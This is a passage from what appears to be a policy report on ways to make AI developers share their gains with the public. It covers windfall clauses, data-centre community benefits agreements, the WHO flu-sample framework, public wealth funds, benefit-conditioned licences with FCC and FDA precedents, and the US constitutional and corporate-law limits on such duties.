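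The payments are calculated like income tax, with a higher rate on each successive slice of pre-tax profit. The last column below gives the paper's example, in which a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion.

| Slice of yearly profit, as a share of world output | Share of the slice given away | Payment in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing | Nothing on the first $268 billion |
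| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent | $24.12 billion on the next $2.412 trillion |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent | $464 billion on the last $2.32 trillion |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent | Profit does not reach this slice |

The company would give away $488.12 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. Each rate applies only to the profit within its bracket, so the company always keeps part of every extra dollar it earns, and the payment never jumps as it does under a threshold clawback.

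When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything. Apple, then the most profitable technology company, earned about 0.06 per cent of world output. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since crossed the line. It earned about $159 billion before tax in 2025, when world output was about $117 trillion, so the first $117 billion would have been exempt:

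payment = 1% × ($159 billion − $117 billion) = $420 million

That is about a quarter of one per cent of Alphabet's profit. To reach the 20 per cent rate, the company would have to earn $1.17 trillion in a year, more than seven times that profit.

Even at this level, the payment depends on how profit is defined. About $30 billion of Alphabet's total came from outside its operations, largely from gains on investments in other companies. Without that income, the payment would fall to about $120 million. OpenAI was still losing money in 2025 and would have owed nothing, although investors valued it at $500 billion that October. O'Keefe and colleagues considered basing payments on a company's market value, which is harder to understate, but a company could then owe money in a year without a profit.

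O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a promise to give away hundreds of billions of dollars need not breach directors' duty under American law to act in the company's interests, because courts judge a decision by the cost that could be expected when it was made. In an earlier paper with the same title, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) supposed that a company had a 1 per cent chance of earning the $5 trillion by 2060 and would then pay $488.12 billion every year. They put the cost in today's terms at about $650 million, using a discount rate of roughly 10 per cent, though a rate of exactly 10 per cent gives about $1 billion. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year alone.

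By the same reasoning, the clause becomes more expensive as a company's prospects improve. If the company's chance of winning were 20 per cent, the $650 million cost would become $13 billion. Companies therefore have most reason to sign before anyone looks likely to win, but by 2026 the leading developers could already make a fair guess about who was likely to win.

### Why a company might sign

Goodwill is one reason. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, offer another, which is that the clause could make a race between developers less dangerous for the developers themselves. In their model, each company chooses how much care to take, and care slows it down. The fastest company wins. Its level of safety, from 0 to 1, is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would leave every company with nothing. If the companies know one another's abilities,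 the winner chooses:

safety = lead over the runner-up ÷ how much companies mind losing

Safety cannot exceed 1. "How much companies mind losing" is 0 if a rival's victory is as good as their own and 1 if it is as bad as the disaster.

If the lead is 0.2 and companies' aversion to losing is 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If every company agrees to give away half the prize and values each donated dollar at 80 cents, losing matters less, because the winner keeps less and the losers also value the donations. Under the model's formula, aversion to losing falls to about 0.28, so safety rises to 0.72. The winner's expected gain also rises, from 0.40 to 0.65 of the full prize, because the better chance of avoiding disaster outweighs the smaller prize. If the companies gave away about 65 per cent, the winner would choose full safety.

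Bova and colleagues propose that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company loses anything by signing first. They found that companies gain more from the clause as the race becomes more dangerous, for example because more companies are competing.

The model assumes that no company can earn a windfall without risking disaster, that safety always slows development and that the winner pays what it owes. Bova and colleagues test part of this last assumption and find that companies would seldom want to abandon the clause once they learned who was ahead. But at that point the winner has not yet chosen how much care to take. Once it has avoided disaster and has the money, paying no longer makes it safer, so the distributor would need a court that could make it pay. Because the clause takes effect only if everyone signs, one company, perhaps in a country with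 no interest in the scheme, could also block it.

### Objections to the clause

Governments could tax the profits. They can compel payment, and voters can remove officials who spend the money badly. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may well be better and do not offer the clause as a substitute. They argue that persuading a few companies is easier than passing a new tax, and that the clause could send money abroad, whereas a tax on American developers would mostly benefit Americans. The international argument is stronger, since a country with no AI industry has little to tax. But O'Keefe and colleagues also list a lower risk of heavy taxation among a company's reasons to sign. A legislature that accepted the pledge instead of a tax would give up assured revenue for a payment that might never come due.

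A company might also try to avoid paying. If it moved the profits to a subsidiary, the contract could cover the whole group's profits. If it sold its AI system to a company that had not signed, the sale price would count as profit. A developer could still keep its profits low for years by spending its income on research and computing power. And a company that earned more than 1 per cent of world output could afford almost any lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest making it pay the distributor's legal costs, but do not claim to have closed every loophole.

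Investors may prefer a rival that has not signed such an agreement, which would put the more public-spirited company at a disadvantage. The proposed remedy is to give the distributor shares instead of cash, so the company can still sell new investors shares with a prior claim on the profits.

No frontier AI developer has announced signing a windfall clause, although O'Keefe worked at OpenAI when the report came out and OpenAI helped fund it. OpenAI instead capped its early investors' returns, and later replaced the cap with a large shareholding for its foundation. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The pledge could be worth a very large sum, but it is a personal promise, and the public has no contract to claim the money.

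### Community benefits agreements

Towns that host data centres have obtained smaller sums much sooner. In a community benefits agreement, a developer contracts with a local government, community groups or both to provide money, jobs or limits on nuisance. In return, the community supports the project or at least does not oppose it, as Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* explains. Some states, including Texas, restrict how local governments can use these contracts.

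Lancaster, Pennsylvania, signed a community benefits agreement in late 2025 with the developers of two AI data-centre campuses. The tenant will be CoreWeave, which rents computing power to AI companies. The main terms below come from the City of Lancaster's *About the Community Benefits Agreement* and the Columbia analysis.

| What the developers owe | What the city can do if they fail |
|---|---|
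| $10 million for economic development and $10 million for sustainability and clean energy | Sue, charge interest, or draw the money from a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay |
| Clean energy for all the data centres' electricity | Collect payments from a separate $10 million letter of credit |
| No more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day at each campus | Seek a court order, which could halt operations |
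| "Good faith" efforts to hire local people | Seek a court order, but with no minimum number of jobs to enforce |

The letters of credit are the best part of the agreement, because the city can collect from a bank without first winning a lawsuit against a developer. The water limit is also easy to enforce, because it is a number that a meter can check. A previous user of the property consumed at least 100,000 gallons a day. The energy term is weaker than it looks, because the developers may meet it by buying certificates for renewable power that someone else generates.

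The contract does not require anyone to create a specific number of jobs, so the city has no reason to determine which of the differing estimates is right. CoreWeave expects about 70 jobs at launch and 175 over time, the contract's background section gives 150, and the Columbia analysis gives 300.

Lancaster did better than El Paso in two respects. It gave the developers no city tax breaks, and anyone who buys a campus must take on all the obligations. But the developers pay each fund in instalments of $2.5 million, building by building, as they finance construction and begin operations. If they build less than they plan, the city will receive less than $20 million.

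The agreement is only a year old, so older projects are a better guide to whether developers deliver. In 2005 the developer of Atlantic Yards, a large housing and arena project in Brooklyn, signed a community benefits agreement with eight local groups. The developer agreed to pay for an independent monitor but never hired one. Under a later agreement with New York State, it would owe $2,000 a month for each affordable flat still missing after May 2025. Almost 880 were missing at the deadline. The penalty would have come to roughly $1.75 million a month, but the state agency chose not to start collecting it. Although the penalty was clear and the shortfall easy to count, residents still depended on officials to enforce the agreement, and those officials preferred to keep the project going.

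The choice of signatories therefore matters as much as the terms. When a city is the only other party, its administration has to enforce the agreement, and World Resources Institute's *Powering Progress* warns that local political will may limit enforcement. A community group that signs can itself sue, but it may have little money for lawyers, and the developer may have chosen it because it was friendly. According to the Columbia analysis, one local group in Lancaster said it had received the text only two days before the council voted.

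### When the public pays for its own benefit

The public's net gain from a community fund depends on the size of the tax break that accompanies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Before Breaking Ground* compares ten agreements between local governments and data-centre developers, most of which include tax relief. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer QTS will pay $300,000 a year for each phase of its project into a "community betterment fund", up to $18 million in total, The Gazette reported. The city will rebate 70 per cent of the project's new property tax for 20 years. The federation estimates that rebate at about $529 million, so the fund would return at most about 3 per cent of it.

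If QTS would have come to Cedar Rapids without the rebate, the city is giving up $529 million and getting $18 million of it back as a gift. In Festus, Missouri, the $40 million in community payments explicitly depends on the developers receiving their tax break.

The federation concludes that none of the ten agreements contains a binding job requirement, but its own descriptions contradict this. Warrenton, Missouri, requires 35 jobs in each of two phases, paying an average of at least $100,000 a year, and the developer must make larger payments in place of tax if it falls short. El Paso can reduce Meta's tax relief.

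In September 2026 Frederick County, Maryland, obtained one of the larger packages. The developer Catellus agreed to provide more than $110 million for schools, parks, fire engines and other projects, and to cut the planned data-centre development by nearly 20 per cent, according to Conduit Street's *Frederick Secures $110M Community Benefits Agreement for Data Center Campus* (2026). The county had already approved the campus, but Catellus still wanted it to promise not to change the zoning rules during construction. The county can move the money between projects without asking Catellus. Catellus must also publicly support a state tax on data-centre equipment if the legislature considers one, which could eventually be worth more to the county than the payments.

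Local opposition has probably improved the offers. By October 2026, technology companies were promising host communities more money, less secrecy or fewer requests for tax breaks, according to Associated Press' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). A town negotiating alone has trouble judging an offer because developers often insist on confidentiality. As of August, Lancaster's was the only signed data-centre agreement of this kind posted publicly, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. The federation had to file public-records requests to get some of the others.

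A city can pass a general rule instead of negotiating an agreement. Memphis, Tennessee, adopted an ordinance in 2025 that reserves a quarter of the property tax from AI data centres for public projects within five miles of them. The neighbours' share comes from tax the company already owes, so the company cannot present it as generosity.

### Vaccines in return for virus samples

The World Health Organization (WHO) has run a benefit-sharing system for pandemic influenza since 2011. It grew out of a dispute with Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to the WHO's laboratory network after learning that an Australian company was using an Indonesian strain to develop a vaccine, which Indonesians might not be able to afford. Other countries needed the samples to track the virus, and manufacturers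 needed them to make vaccines. After four years of negotiation, the WHO's member states adopted the system as the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

Under the framework, countries give the network samples of flu viruses that might cause a pandemic. A manufacturer that wants these samples must first sign a contract with the WHO. Makers of vaccines and antiviral drugs choose at least two commitments from a list of six. For example, they can donate at least 10 per cent of their pandemic vaccine as they produce it, reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, or license their technology to manufacturers in developing countries. Companies that use the network also together pay $28 million a year, half of its estimated running costs. These contracts have secured the WHO more than 400 million doses of vaccine for a future pandemic.

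The exchange is enforceable mainly because manufacturers sign the contract before they receive the sample. The WHO is a party to the contract, the quantities are specific, and disputes that the two sides cannot settle go to binding arbitration. Manufacturers also need new samples, because flu viruses change and last year's sample may be useless. A company that broke its contract would risk losing access to the next sample.

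The yearly payments have arrived, but the vaccine donations remain untested because no flu pandemic has occurred since 2011. In an emergency, a government might stop a factory from exporting doses until its own population had been vaccinated, regardless of the contract the manufacturer had signed. Technology has also widened a gap in the framework, because the contract covers physical samples, but a company can now begin work on a vaccine from a virus's published genetic sequence.

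AI developers need several things from public bodies, but few are as hard to replace as a sample of a new virus. They need land and electricity, but a developer that dislikes one state's terms can often build in another. They have also needed enormous amounts of text, but they have already copied most of what is public. Medical records may be the closest equivalent, because a developer that promises better diagnosis needs detailed records of what happened to real patients, and a national health service may hold tens of millions of these records in one system.

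Such a health service could grant access one year at a time, while protecting patients' privacy, in return for free use of any diagnostic tool the developer built with the records. If the developer failed to supply the tool, the service would withhold the next year's data. This would work less well than withholding a virus sample, because the developer would still have a model trained on the earlier records. The contract would need a further remedy, such as a duty to stop selling the tool. Other health services would also have to ask for similar terms, or the developer could go to whichever one asked for least. The WHO could insist on its conditions because countries sent their virus samples through a single network.

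### Public shares and wealth funds

If the public owns shares in a developer, it gains as the company becomes more valuable, and no one has to define a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues considered a fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay dividends to everyone. They liked that it would start at once, but pointed out that large stakes would be very expensive. A company's directors can also block an unwelcome buyer, often once it holds as little as 10 or 15 per cent. At Alphabet, the founders control the votes no matter how many shares others buy.

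Politicians and developers proposed several such funds in 2025 and 2026. In February 2025 President Trump ordered officials to plan an American sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, though not specifically for AI. The fund did not exist by the end of the year, but the government did take its stake in Intel that August. In South Korea, Lee Jae-myung suggested in March 2025 that the public might own 30 per cent of a future Korean company on the scale of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips. Lee became president in June, and his government later launched a fund of 150 trillion won (about $100 billion) to invest public and private money in AI and other industries. The fund does not automatically give citizens a 30 per cent stake in any company.

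In September 2025 Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", in which leading AI companies would pay for training and infrastructure. The proposal was part of a policy roadmap rather than a bill. A month later, Anthropic included national wealth funds with stakes in AI in a list of ideas for governments to study if AI severely disrupted the economy. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund that could pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left governments and AI companies to work out where the money would come from, and did not commit any of its own.

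In a 2021 essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a more precise proposal. Large companies would give shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value each year to a fund for all American adults. A company worth $1 trillion would contribute $25 billion in the first year, or about $93 for each adult. Legislators could debate that figure, but they cannot tell from the 2026 proposal how much OpenAI would pay, if anything.

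Supporters of such funds often cite Alaska, which has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. The state owned the land that held much of the oil, so companies had to agree to pay royalties before they could drill, and the state constitution reserves at least a quarter of those royalties for the fund. The dividend itself has less legal protection. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend money, and the following year Alaska's supreme court ruled that the legislature must approve the payment each year, regardless of the formula in state law. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

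## Licences that depend on delivering a benefit

Alaska could charge oil companies a royalty because they needed its consent to drill. A government that licenses an activity has similar leverage. If the licence is conditional, the government keeps that leverage after the activity begins, because it can fine a holder who breaks the conditions or revoke the licence.

Suppose a government licenses one company to run the ferry to an island and requires it to provide a winter service. The licence sets a milestone of four sailings a day by 1 November, and the government checks this against the harbour master's log. The company pays a fine for each missed sailing and loses the route after 60. Taking the route away helps the islanders only if another company has a boat available to run the service.

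Most licences for dangerous technology require only that it be safe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, does not close safe reactors because their electricity is expensive. But since 1962, American drug makers have had to prove that a new drug is both safe and effective. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) take the FDA as one model for approving AI systems in stages, but their scheme would require developers to show only that a system is safe.

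### New Jersey's broadband bargain

Until the 1990s New Jersey limited its main telephone company to a set return on its investment. In May 1993 the state's utility board approved a plan that gave the company, which later became Verizon New Jersey, some freedom over prices but kept the price of basic phone service capped. In return the company promised to bring broadband to its whole territory by the end of 2010, under a programme called Opportunity New Jersey. A second plan in 2003 kept the promise in place.

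The definition of broadband caused most of the later trouble. According to the New Jersey Board of Public Utilities' *In the Matter of Verizon New Jersey, Inc.'s Alleged Failure to Comply* (2014), the 1993 plan described technology that could handle speeds of "up to" 45 megabits per second or more, enough for high-definition video. Many residents took this to mean fibre-optic cable, but a far slower connection also falls within "up to" 45 megabits. For years Verizon had reported progress using DSL, which sends data over old copper phone lines, and the board had not objected.

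In March 2012 the board ordered Verizon to show why it should not be found in breach. Verizon replied that it had met the target and that broadband had reached more than 99 per cent of the state's census blocks. The board never ruled on whether Verizon was in breach. Its staff negotiated a settlement with the company, and the board approved it in April 2014.

Under the settlement, Verizon had to provide broadband only after 35 households or small businesses in a census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, had requested it, each signing a one-year contract and paying a $100 deposit. The applicants also had to have no access to cable broadband or 4G mobile service. Verizon then had nine months to provide the service, or up to fifteen if it met delays, and could use wireless or satellite. The connection had to be only as fast as Verizon's slowest existing DSL service, which objectors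 pointed out was below the federal standard of 4 megabits per second. Verizon's duty would expire by the end of 2017.

The state's ratepayer advocate, the New Jersey Division of Rate Counsel, had signed the earlier plans but took no part in the settlement talks. The division argued in its *Appeal In the Matter of Verizon New Jersey, Inc.'s Alleged Failure* (2014) that the settlement moved the burden from the company to its customers and that the board should have held a hearing on the disputed facts. It was still filing briefs the following year (*Appeal In the Matter of Verizon New Jersey, Inc.'s Alleged Failure*, 2015).

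The board had a reasonable case on some points. It had never ordered fibre, and it would have struggled to punish Verizon for using a technology it had accepted for years. Some objectors misread the threshold of 35 as a limit on how many people Verizon would serve, when it was the number needed to trigger service across the tract. Others claimed that customers had paid about $15 billion in surcharges and tax benefits for a network they never received. The board replied that no surcharge had existed and that no rate increase or tax relief had been dedicated to the programme. That answers the claim about surcharges but doesn't show how much Verizon had gained from 21 years of lighter price regulation.

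Most of New Jersey got broadband of some kind. The state's association of counties estimated that 2 to 7 per cent of residents and businesses in seven counties, several of them rural, had no fixed connection. Verizon might have built much of its network without the bargain, because it was also competing with cable companies. The promise mattered most in places that were unprofitable to serve, and these were the places that still lacked the promised service. A county and 17 towns later petitioned the board over Verizon's failing copper lines and missing fibre. *New Jersey towns reach settlement with Verizon*, an article by Speed Matters on a union's website, reports that the company agreed to maintain the copper and run fibre to certain locations in a settlement it filed (Verizon, 2017).

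### Deadlines for using the airwaves

A company that holds a licence for a band of radio frequencies can keep rivals off those frequencies even if it never uses them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore attaches build-out requirements to most wireless licences. The holder must start using the frequencies by a deadline, for example by covering a set share of the population within five years and a larger share within ten.

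The FCC enforces these deadlines largely by computer. A licence holder must certify that it has met the requirement. If it does not certify this, the system marks the licence for termination 30 days after the deadline and the FCC publishes a notice. The holder then has another 30 days to prove that it built on time. If it does not, the licence ends automatically, without an official having to decide to end it.

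The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 26,217 licences in five services, using data from September 2013. The table gives the results from GAO's *Spectrum Management* (2014).

| Service | Requirement met | Licence terminated for missing it | Holder asked for more time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business radio systems | 96% | 3% | Under 1% |
| Mobile phone and data (PCS) | 88% | 2% | 5% |
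| Fixed microwave links | 60% | 21% | Under 1% |
| 39 GHz links | 50% | 29% | 100% |
| 220 MHz radio and paging | 19% | 55% | 50% |
| All five | 75% | 14% | 9% |

The remaining licences mostly ended before their deadline or lost only some of their frequencies. The FCC granted 74 per cent of the requests for more time. Under its rules, a company can get an extension for a problem outside its control, such as a lack of equipment, but not just because it failed to raise money. A lack of equipment was the main problem in the two services with the worst results, where the FCC had in effect set a deadline for using products that manufacturers were not yet making.

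These figures show more enforcement than any of the tax programmes for data centres, but a single company held 1,955 of the 3,580 terminated licences. Without those, the share terminated falls from 14 to about 7 per cent. The high success rate for mobile phones is also hard to interpret. The threat of losing a licence may have made companies build, or they may have been building anyway to recover what they paid at auction. Some experts GAO interviewed thought the requirements were too weak. The FCC asks holders of auctioned licences for maps and other documents, but it does not send inspectors to see what they have built.

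Automatic termination is harder to apply to a large company. EchoStar, which owns the satellite-television business DISH, held licences that required it to build a national 5G network, and officials hoped it would become the fourth major US mobile carrier. In September 2024 it asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to extend its deadlines, and the FCC agreed two days later in exchange for a low-cost phone plan and faster building in some markets, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *FCC approves EchoStar/Dish request to extend timeline for its 5G buildout* (2024).

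In May 2025, under a new chairman, Brendan Carr, the FCC began investigating whether EchoStar had met its obligations and whether to cancel one of the extensions. EchoStar then agreed to sell much of its spectrum to AT&T and SpaceX. Carr ended the investigation and directed staff to find that the company had satisfied the relevant requirements, as Broadband Breakfast's *Carr Ends EchoStar Probes* reports. The sales came to $42.6 billion, according to Capacity's *FCC approves $40bn EchoStar spectrum sale to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026). The threat of enforcement may have pushed EchoStar to sell, so the public will probably get more use from the spectrum. But the public will not get the fourth carrier that EchoStar promised, and EchoStar still made a fortune from the sales.

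The buyers took on new obligations. When the FCC approved the transfer to AT&T in May 2026, it waived the existing deadline for one band but required AT&T to build faster than the company had proposed. It also made EchoStar put $2.4 billion into a fund for the businesses that had built its network or leased it tower space. Many of them said EchoStar had refused to pay, and Capacity put their unpaid contracts at more than $9 billion. EchoStar disputed the claims.

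Seven weeks later DISH Wireless, the subsidiary that had signed those contracts, filed for bankruptcy. Its filings raised the possibility of using the fund to repay an $8.8 billion loan from another EchoStar company. The FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) barred EchoStar and its affiliates from claiming any of the money, which the agency could do because it had kept the power to change the fund's rules. A licence that makes one company responsible for a benefit should also cover the subsidiary that signs the contracts and whoever later buys the licence.

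### Drugs sold before their benefit is proven

With some drugs, as with many of the benefits AI developers promise, nobody knows when permission is given whether the benefit exists. The FDA created accelerated approval in 1992, during the AIDS crisis, to deal with this problem. It lets a company sell a drug for a serious condition based on an indirect measure, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients live longer or feel better. If the trial fails, the FDA can withdraw the approval.

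In a 2024 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. After a median of 6.3 years, the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, companies had withdrawn 10, and 7 were still undecided. Confirmatory trials had shown longer life or better quality of life for only 20 of the 46 (43 per cent). The FDA had converted others on indirect evidence, such as a longer time before the cancer grew. A regulator can therefore record an obligation as met while the promised benefit is still unproven.

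Some trials also run late. In 2022 the health department's inspector general found that 35 of the 104 drug applications with unfinished confirmatory trials had at least one trial past its original completion date. Companies earn money from these drugs in the meantime, so they have little reason to hurry.

Makena, an injection meant to prevent premature birth, took twelve years to go from approval to withdrawal. The FDA approved it in 2011 after a trial with 463 women. The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700, and its 2019 results showed almost no difference between Makena and a placebo. About 11.0 per cent of the women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5 per cent of those on the placebo. The FDA's outside advisers voted nine to seven in favour of withdrawing it. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company demanded a hearing, and the FDA withdrew the drug in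 April 2023.

The company's defence had some merit. Most women in the second trial lived outside the United States, many of them in Russia and Ukraine, and they had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first. Some doctors also wanted to keep the only approved treatment for American women at high risk. But the approval had helped to push the trial abroad, because once American women could get Makena from a doctor, few had reason to join a trial in which they might receive a placebo.

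Congress changed the rules in December 2022. The FDA may now require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it approves a drug, and it must set the trial's terms, including a target completion date, by the time of approval. Companies report on progress about every six months, and failing to pursue the trial diligently is itself a violation. The law also replaced the long hearing for withdrawing an approval with a faster procedure. The law still allows the FDA to accept another indirect measure as confirmation.

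### What an AI licence could require

A government could license the training of a frontier model, its release to the public or the operation of the data centre it runs in. The choice determines which benefits are fair to require and who suffers if the government revokes the licence.

| What the government licenses | Benefit it could fairly require | Who loses if it withdraws the licence |
|---|---|---|
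| Training a new model | Computing time for public researchers, or a later report on what the model achieved | Mainly the developer, since nobody is using the model yet |
| Releasing a model | Access for public hospitals or laboratories, and money for an independent trial | Everyone who relies on the model |
| Running a data centre | Local training, or backup power for the grid | Workers, the town and users who may live anywhere |

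A developer can guarantee to give scientists access to a model, pay for a trial and hand over the data, but it cannot guarantee a cure. As with drugs, the trial should begin before the general release, while some hospitals still lack the model and can be compared with those that have it.

The main American licensing proposals of 2025 and 2026 do not require developers to deliver a public benefit. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would bar developers from deploying an advanced system unless they took part in a federal testing programme, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. Both the bill and Amodei's five principles concern risk. President Joe Biden's January 2025 order on building AI data centres on federal land came closer. It would have required developers to bring clean power and pay their own costs, but Trump revoked it that July.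 Singapore, which rations new data-centre capacity, chose four proposals in 2023 partly for what they would contribute to its economy. This kind of selection lets officials compare promised benefits but does not by itself ensure that developers deliver them.

Withdrawing a release licence is the hardest step to carry out. A hospital may have built its appointments system around a model, and a small business may have no staff who can do the work without it. The government can close a model quickly, as Anthropic's withdrawal of Fable 5 in June 2026 showed, but in that case it was responding to a danger. A regulator would find it much harder to justify the same disruption on the grounds that a developer had given free access to too few laboratories. The developer would know this and have little reason to fear the penalty.

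A better penalty would not affect existing users. Suppose a developer promises to give 200 public laboratories the same access as its paying customers within two years. Before release, it deposits $100 million with a bank. Every six months, another 50 laboratories are due to receive access. If they do, the developer gets $25 million back. If they don't, that $25 million goes to the laboratories to buy computing power elsewhere. After two missed milestones, the regulator stops considering the developer's next model until the developer catches up.

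Refusing new permissions to a company that hasn't delivered its promised benefits works better for AI than it would for a telephone network, because AI developers replace their models often and would soon need another permission. But blocking the next model could also delay whatever good that model would do. The regulator would have to define what counts as a new model, or the developer could avoid the rule by releasing one as a series of small updates. The regulator should never accept extra benefits in place of a safety test, because a model that could help someone build a weapon is no less dangerous when 200 laboratories use it.

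Someone would also have to verify the access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of developers, from a time-limited check of particular systems to continuous verification that could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two are not yet feasible. The proposed audits would cover safety and security, but the method could also apply to benefits. Confirming that a laboratory has working access is much easier than establishing that a model is safe, because an auditor could ask the laboratory.

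### Limits in the US Constitution

Developers could challenge a licence as a restriction on speech. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the First Amendment protects AI models. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, and the text that people produce with a model, but probably not the model's weights (the numbers set during training). If courts protect some of this, a rule requiring permission to release a model would be a "prior restraint", a restriction imposed before the speech occurs.

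Courts accept some licensing of this kind if it has safeguards. The law must set clear standards for approval, officials must decide promptly, the applicant must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. Mark and Scher think a safety licence could meet these requirements, especially if it controls what a model can do rather than the opinions it expresses. They argue that Congress would have to pass a new law, since existing agencies lack the authority.

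A benefit duty is harder to defend. "Benefits all of humanity" is so vague that an official could use it to refuse almost anyone a licence. If a regulator turned down a model because it wrote good novels but was poor at chemistry, a court would probably treat the refusal as a judgment about content. The government would then have to show that the rule was narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and few restrictions pass that test. A duty to provide money, access or computing time is legally safer because it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

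Even a duty to report may be unlawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that California probably could not make social-media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the number of drug candidates in human trials should be easier to defend, because that information is more purely factual.

Property rights create a separate limit that matters most for data centres. In *Nollan* (1987), California officials would let a family replace its beach house with a larger one only if the public could walk across the property. The Supreme Court held that a condition on a land-use permit must have an "essential nexus" with the harm the project would cause. In *Dolan* (1994), a city would let a shop owner expand only in return for land for flood control and a cycle path. The Court added that the demand must be roughly proportional to the project's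 effects. It later applied both rules to demands for money.

Many state courts had exempted fees set by a legislature from the limits on permit conditions, and applied those limits only to demands that officials made of one applicant. In *Sheetz* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that exemption. George Sheetz had paid a California county $23,420 towards road improvements to put a prefabricated house on his land. The Court did not decide whether the fee was too high, or whether a fee for a whole class of projects must be as closely tailored as one for a single site.

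Suppose a county needs to spend $10 million widening a road, and a new data centre will account for 30 per cent of the traffic that makes this necessary. The county could ask the developer for about $3 million. It would have trouble justifying a demand for the full $10 million, and even more if it wanted the money for cancer research. The benefits that developers talk about most are therefore the hardest to require through a local permit.

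The limit does not apply to ordinary taxes. A government also has much more freedom to attach conditions to a subsidy, because the company has no right to the money. For example, a city's contract for a tax break can require the company to create jobs, but a court might strike down the same requirement in a building permit. Utility approvals follow separate rules.

A federal release licence would raise a different property question. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers surrender part of their crop, without payment, as a condition of selling the rest. A developer could argue that the same rule bars a licence from requiring it to give away computing time. The Court distinguished an earlier case, which had allowed regulators to require data from pesticide makers before they could sell their products. A duty to disclose results therefore has better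 support than a duty to hand over part of the product, though no court has ruled on either duty in a case about an AI model.

### Large firms and favoured uses

Critics of licensing argue that it protects the companies that already have licences. A benefit duty could make this worse, because free access for 200 laboratories would cost Google little and might bankrupt a startup. A legislature can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers and making the duty grow with revenue. It could also let companies share an obligation. When two companies divide a mobile-phone licence, the FCC lets them agree which of them will meet the build-out requirement.

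Even with exemptions, the public may come to depend on the company that provides the benefit. If every public hospital used one developer's free software, rivals would struggle to sell to hospitals and a regulator would hesitate to punish the developer. New Jersey faced something like this in 2014, when the people still without broadband had no other company to turn to. A licence could instead require the developer to pay for vouchers that hospitals could spend on any supplier's tools. The developer might resist this duty more strongly, because it would lose the chance to make hospitals dependent on its own software.

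Officials may also choose the wrong benefit. They could require help with drug discovery when a model would do more good in schools, or favour the uses that make the best announcements. In 1993 nobody in New Jersey could have known how people would use the internet in 2010, and the board was right not to insist on one technology. But it failed to set a minimum speed, so Verizon could count connections that were barely adequate. A licence can set the minimum each person must receive without specifying how to deliver it.

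A simpler alternative is to tax the developer and let elected officials decide what to buy. Several of the people GAO interviewed preferred subsidies to build-out requirements for bringing service to rural areas. Taxing and spending is usually the better choice when the benefit is for sale, as teacher training and hospital software are. A licence is more useful for things that only the developer can supply, such as early access to an unreleased model or the records of how well it performed, because the developer can refuse to sell them at any price.

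## Enforcing developers' missions and public statements in court

No American licence yet requires a frontier AI developer to deliver a public benefit, but two of the leading developers have written one into their founding documents. OpenAI's mission is to benefit all of humanity, and Anthropic's charter names humanity's "long-term benefit". These statements have some legal force, but few people can ask a court to enforce them, and they are so broad that a judge would struggle to decide whether a company had broken them.

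| Area of law | Who can sue | What they must show |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law | State attorneys general and, in limited cases, a charity's directors or donors | The people in charge misused a charity's assets or abandoned its purpose |
| Public benefit corporation (PBC) law in Delaware | Shareholders who together own 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less | Directors failed to balance the interests that the law lists |
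| Consumer protection | Public officials and, in many states, customers | The company misled people or treated them unfairly |

Consumer-protection law lets the most people sue, but it varies by state. In California, the attorney general and local prosecutors can seek penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, while private individuals can sue only if they lost money or property because of the violation. Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can enforce the main federal law.

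### What Delaware requires of a public benefit corporation

Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in the charter. The law does not specify how much weight to give each. Directors meet this duty if they inform themselves, have no personal stake in the decision, and do not choose something that no person of sound judgement would approve.

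Suppose a developer could either give public hospitals a diagnostic tool, at a cost of $100 million a year, or charge them for it. A board that studied both options would almost certainly meet its legal duties whichever it chose. The law protects directors who want to be generous but does little to compel directors who don't.

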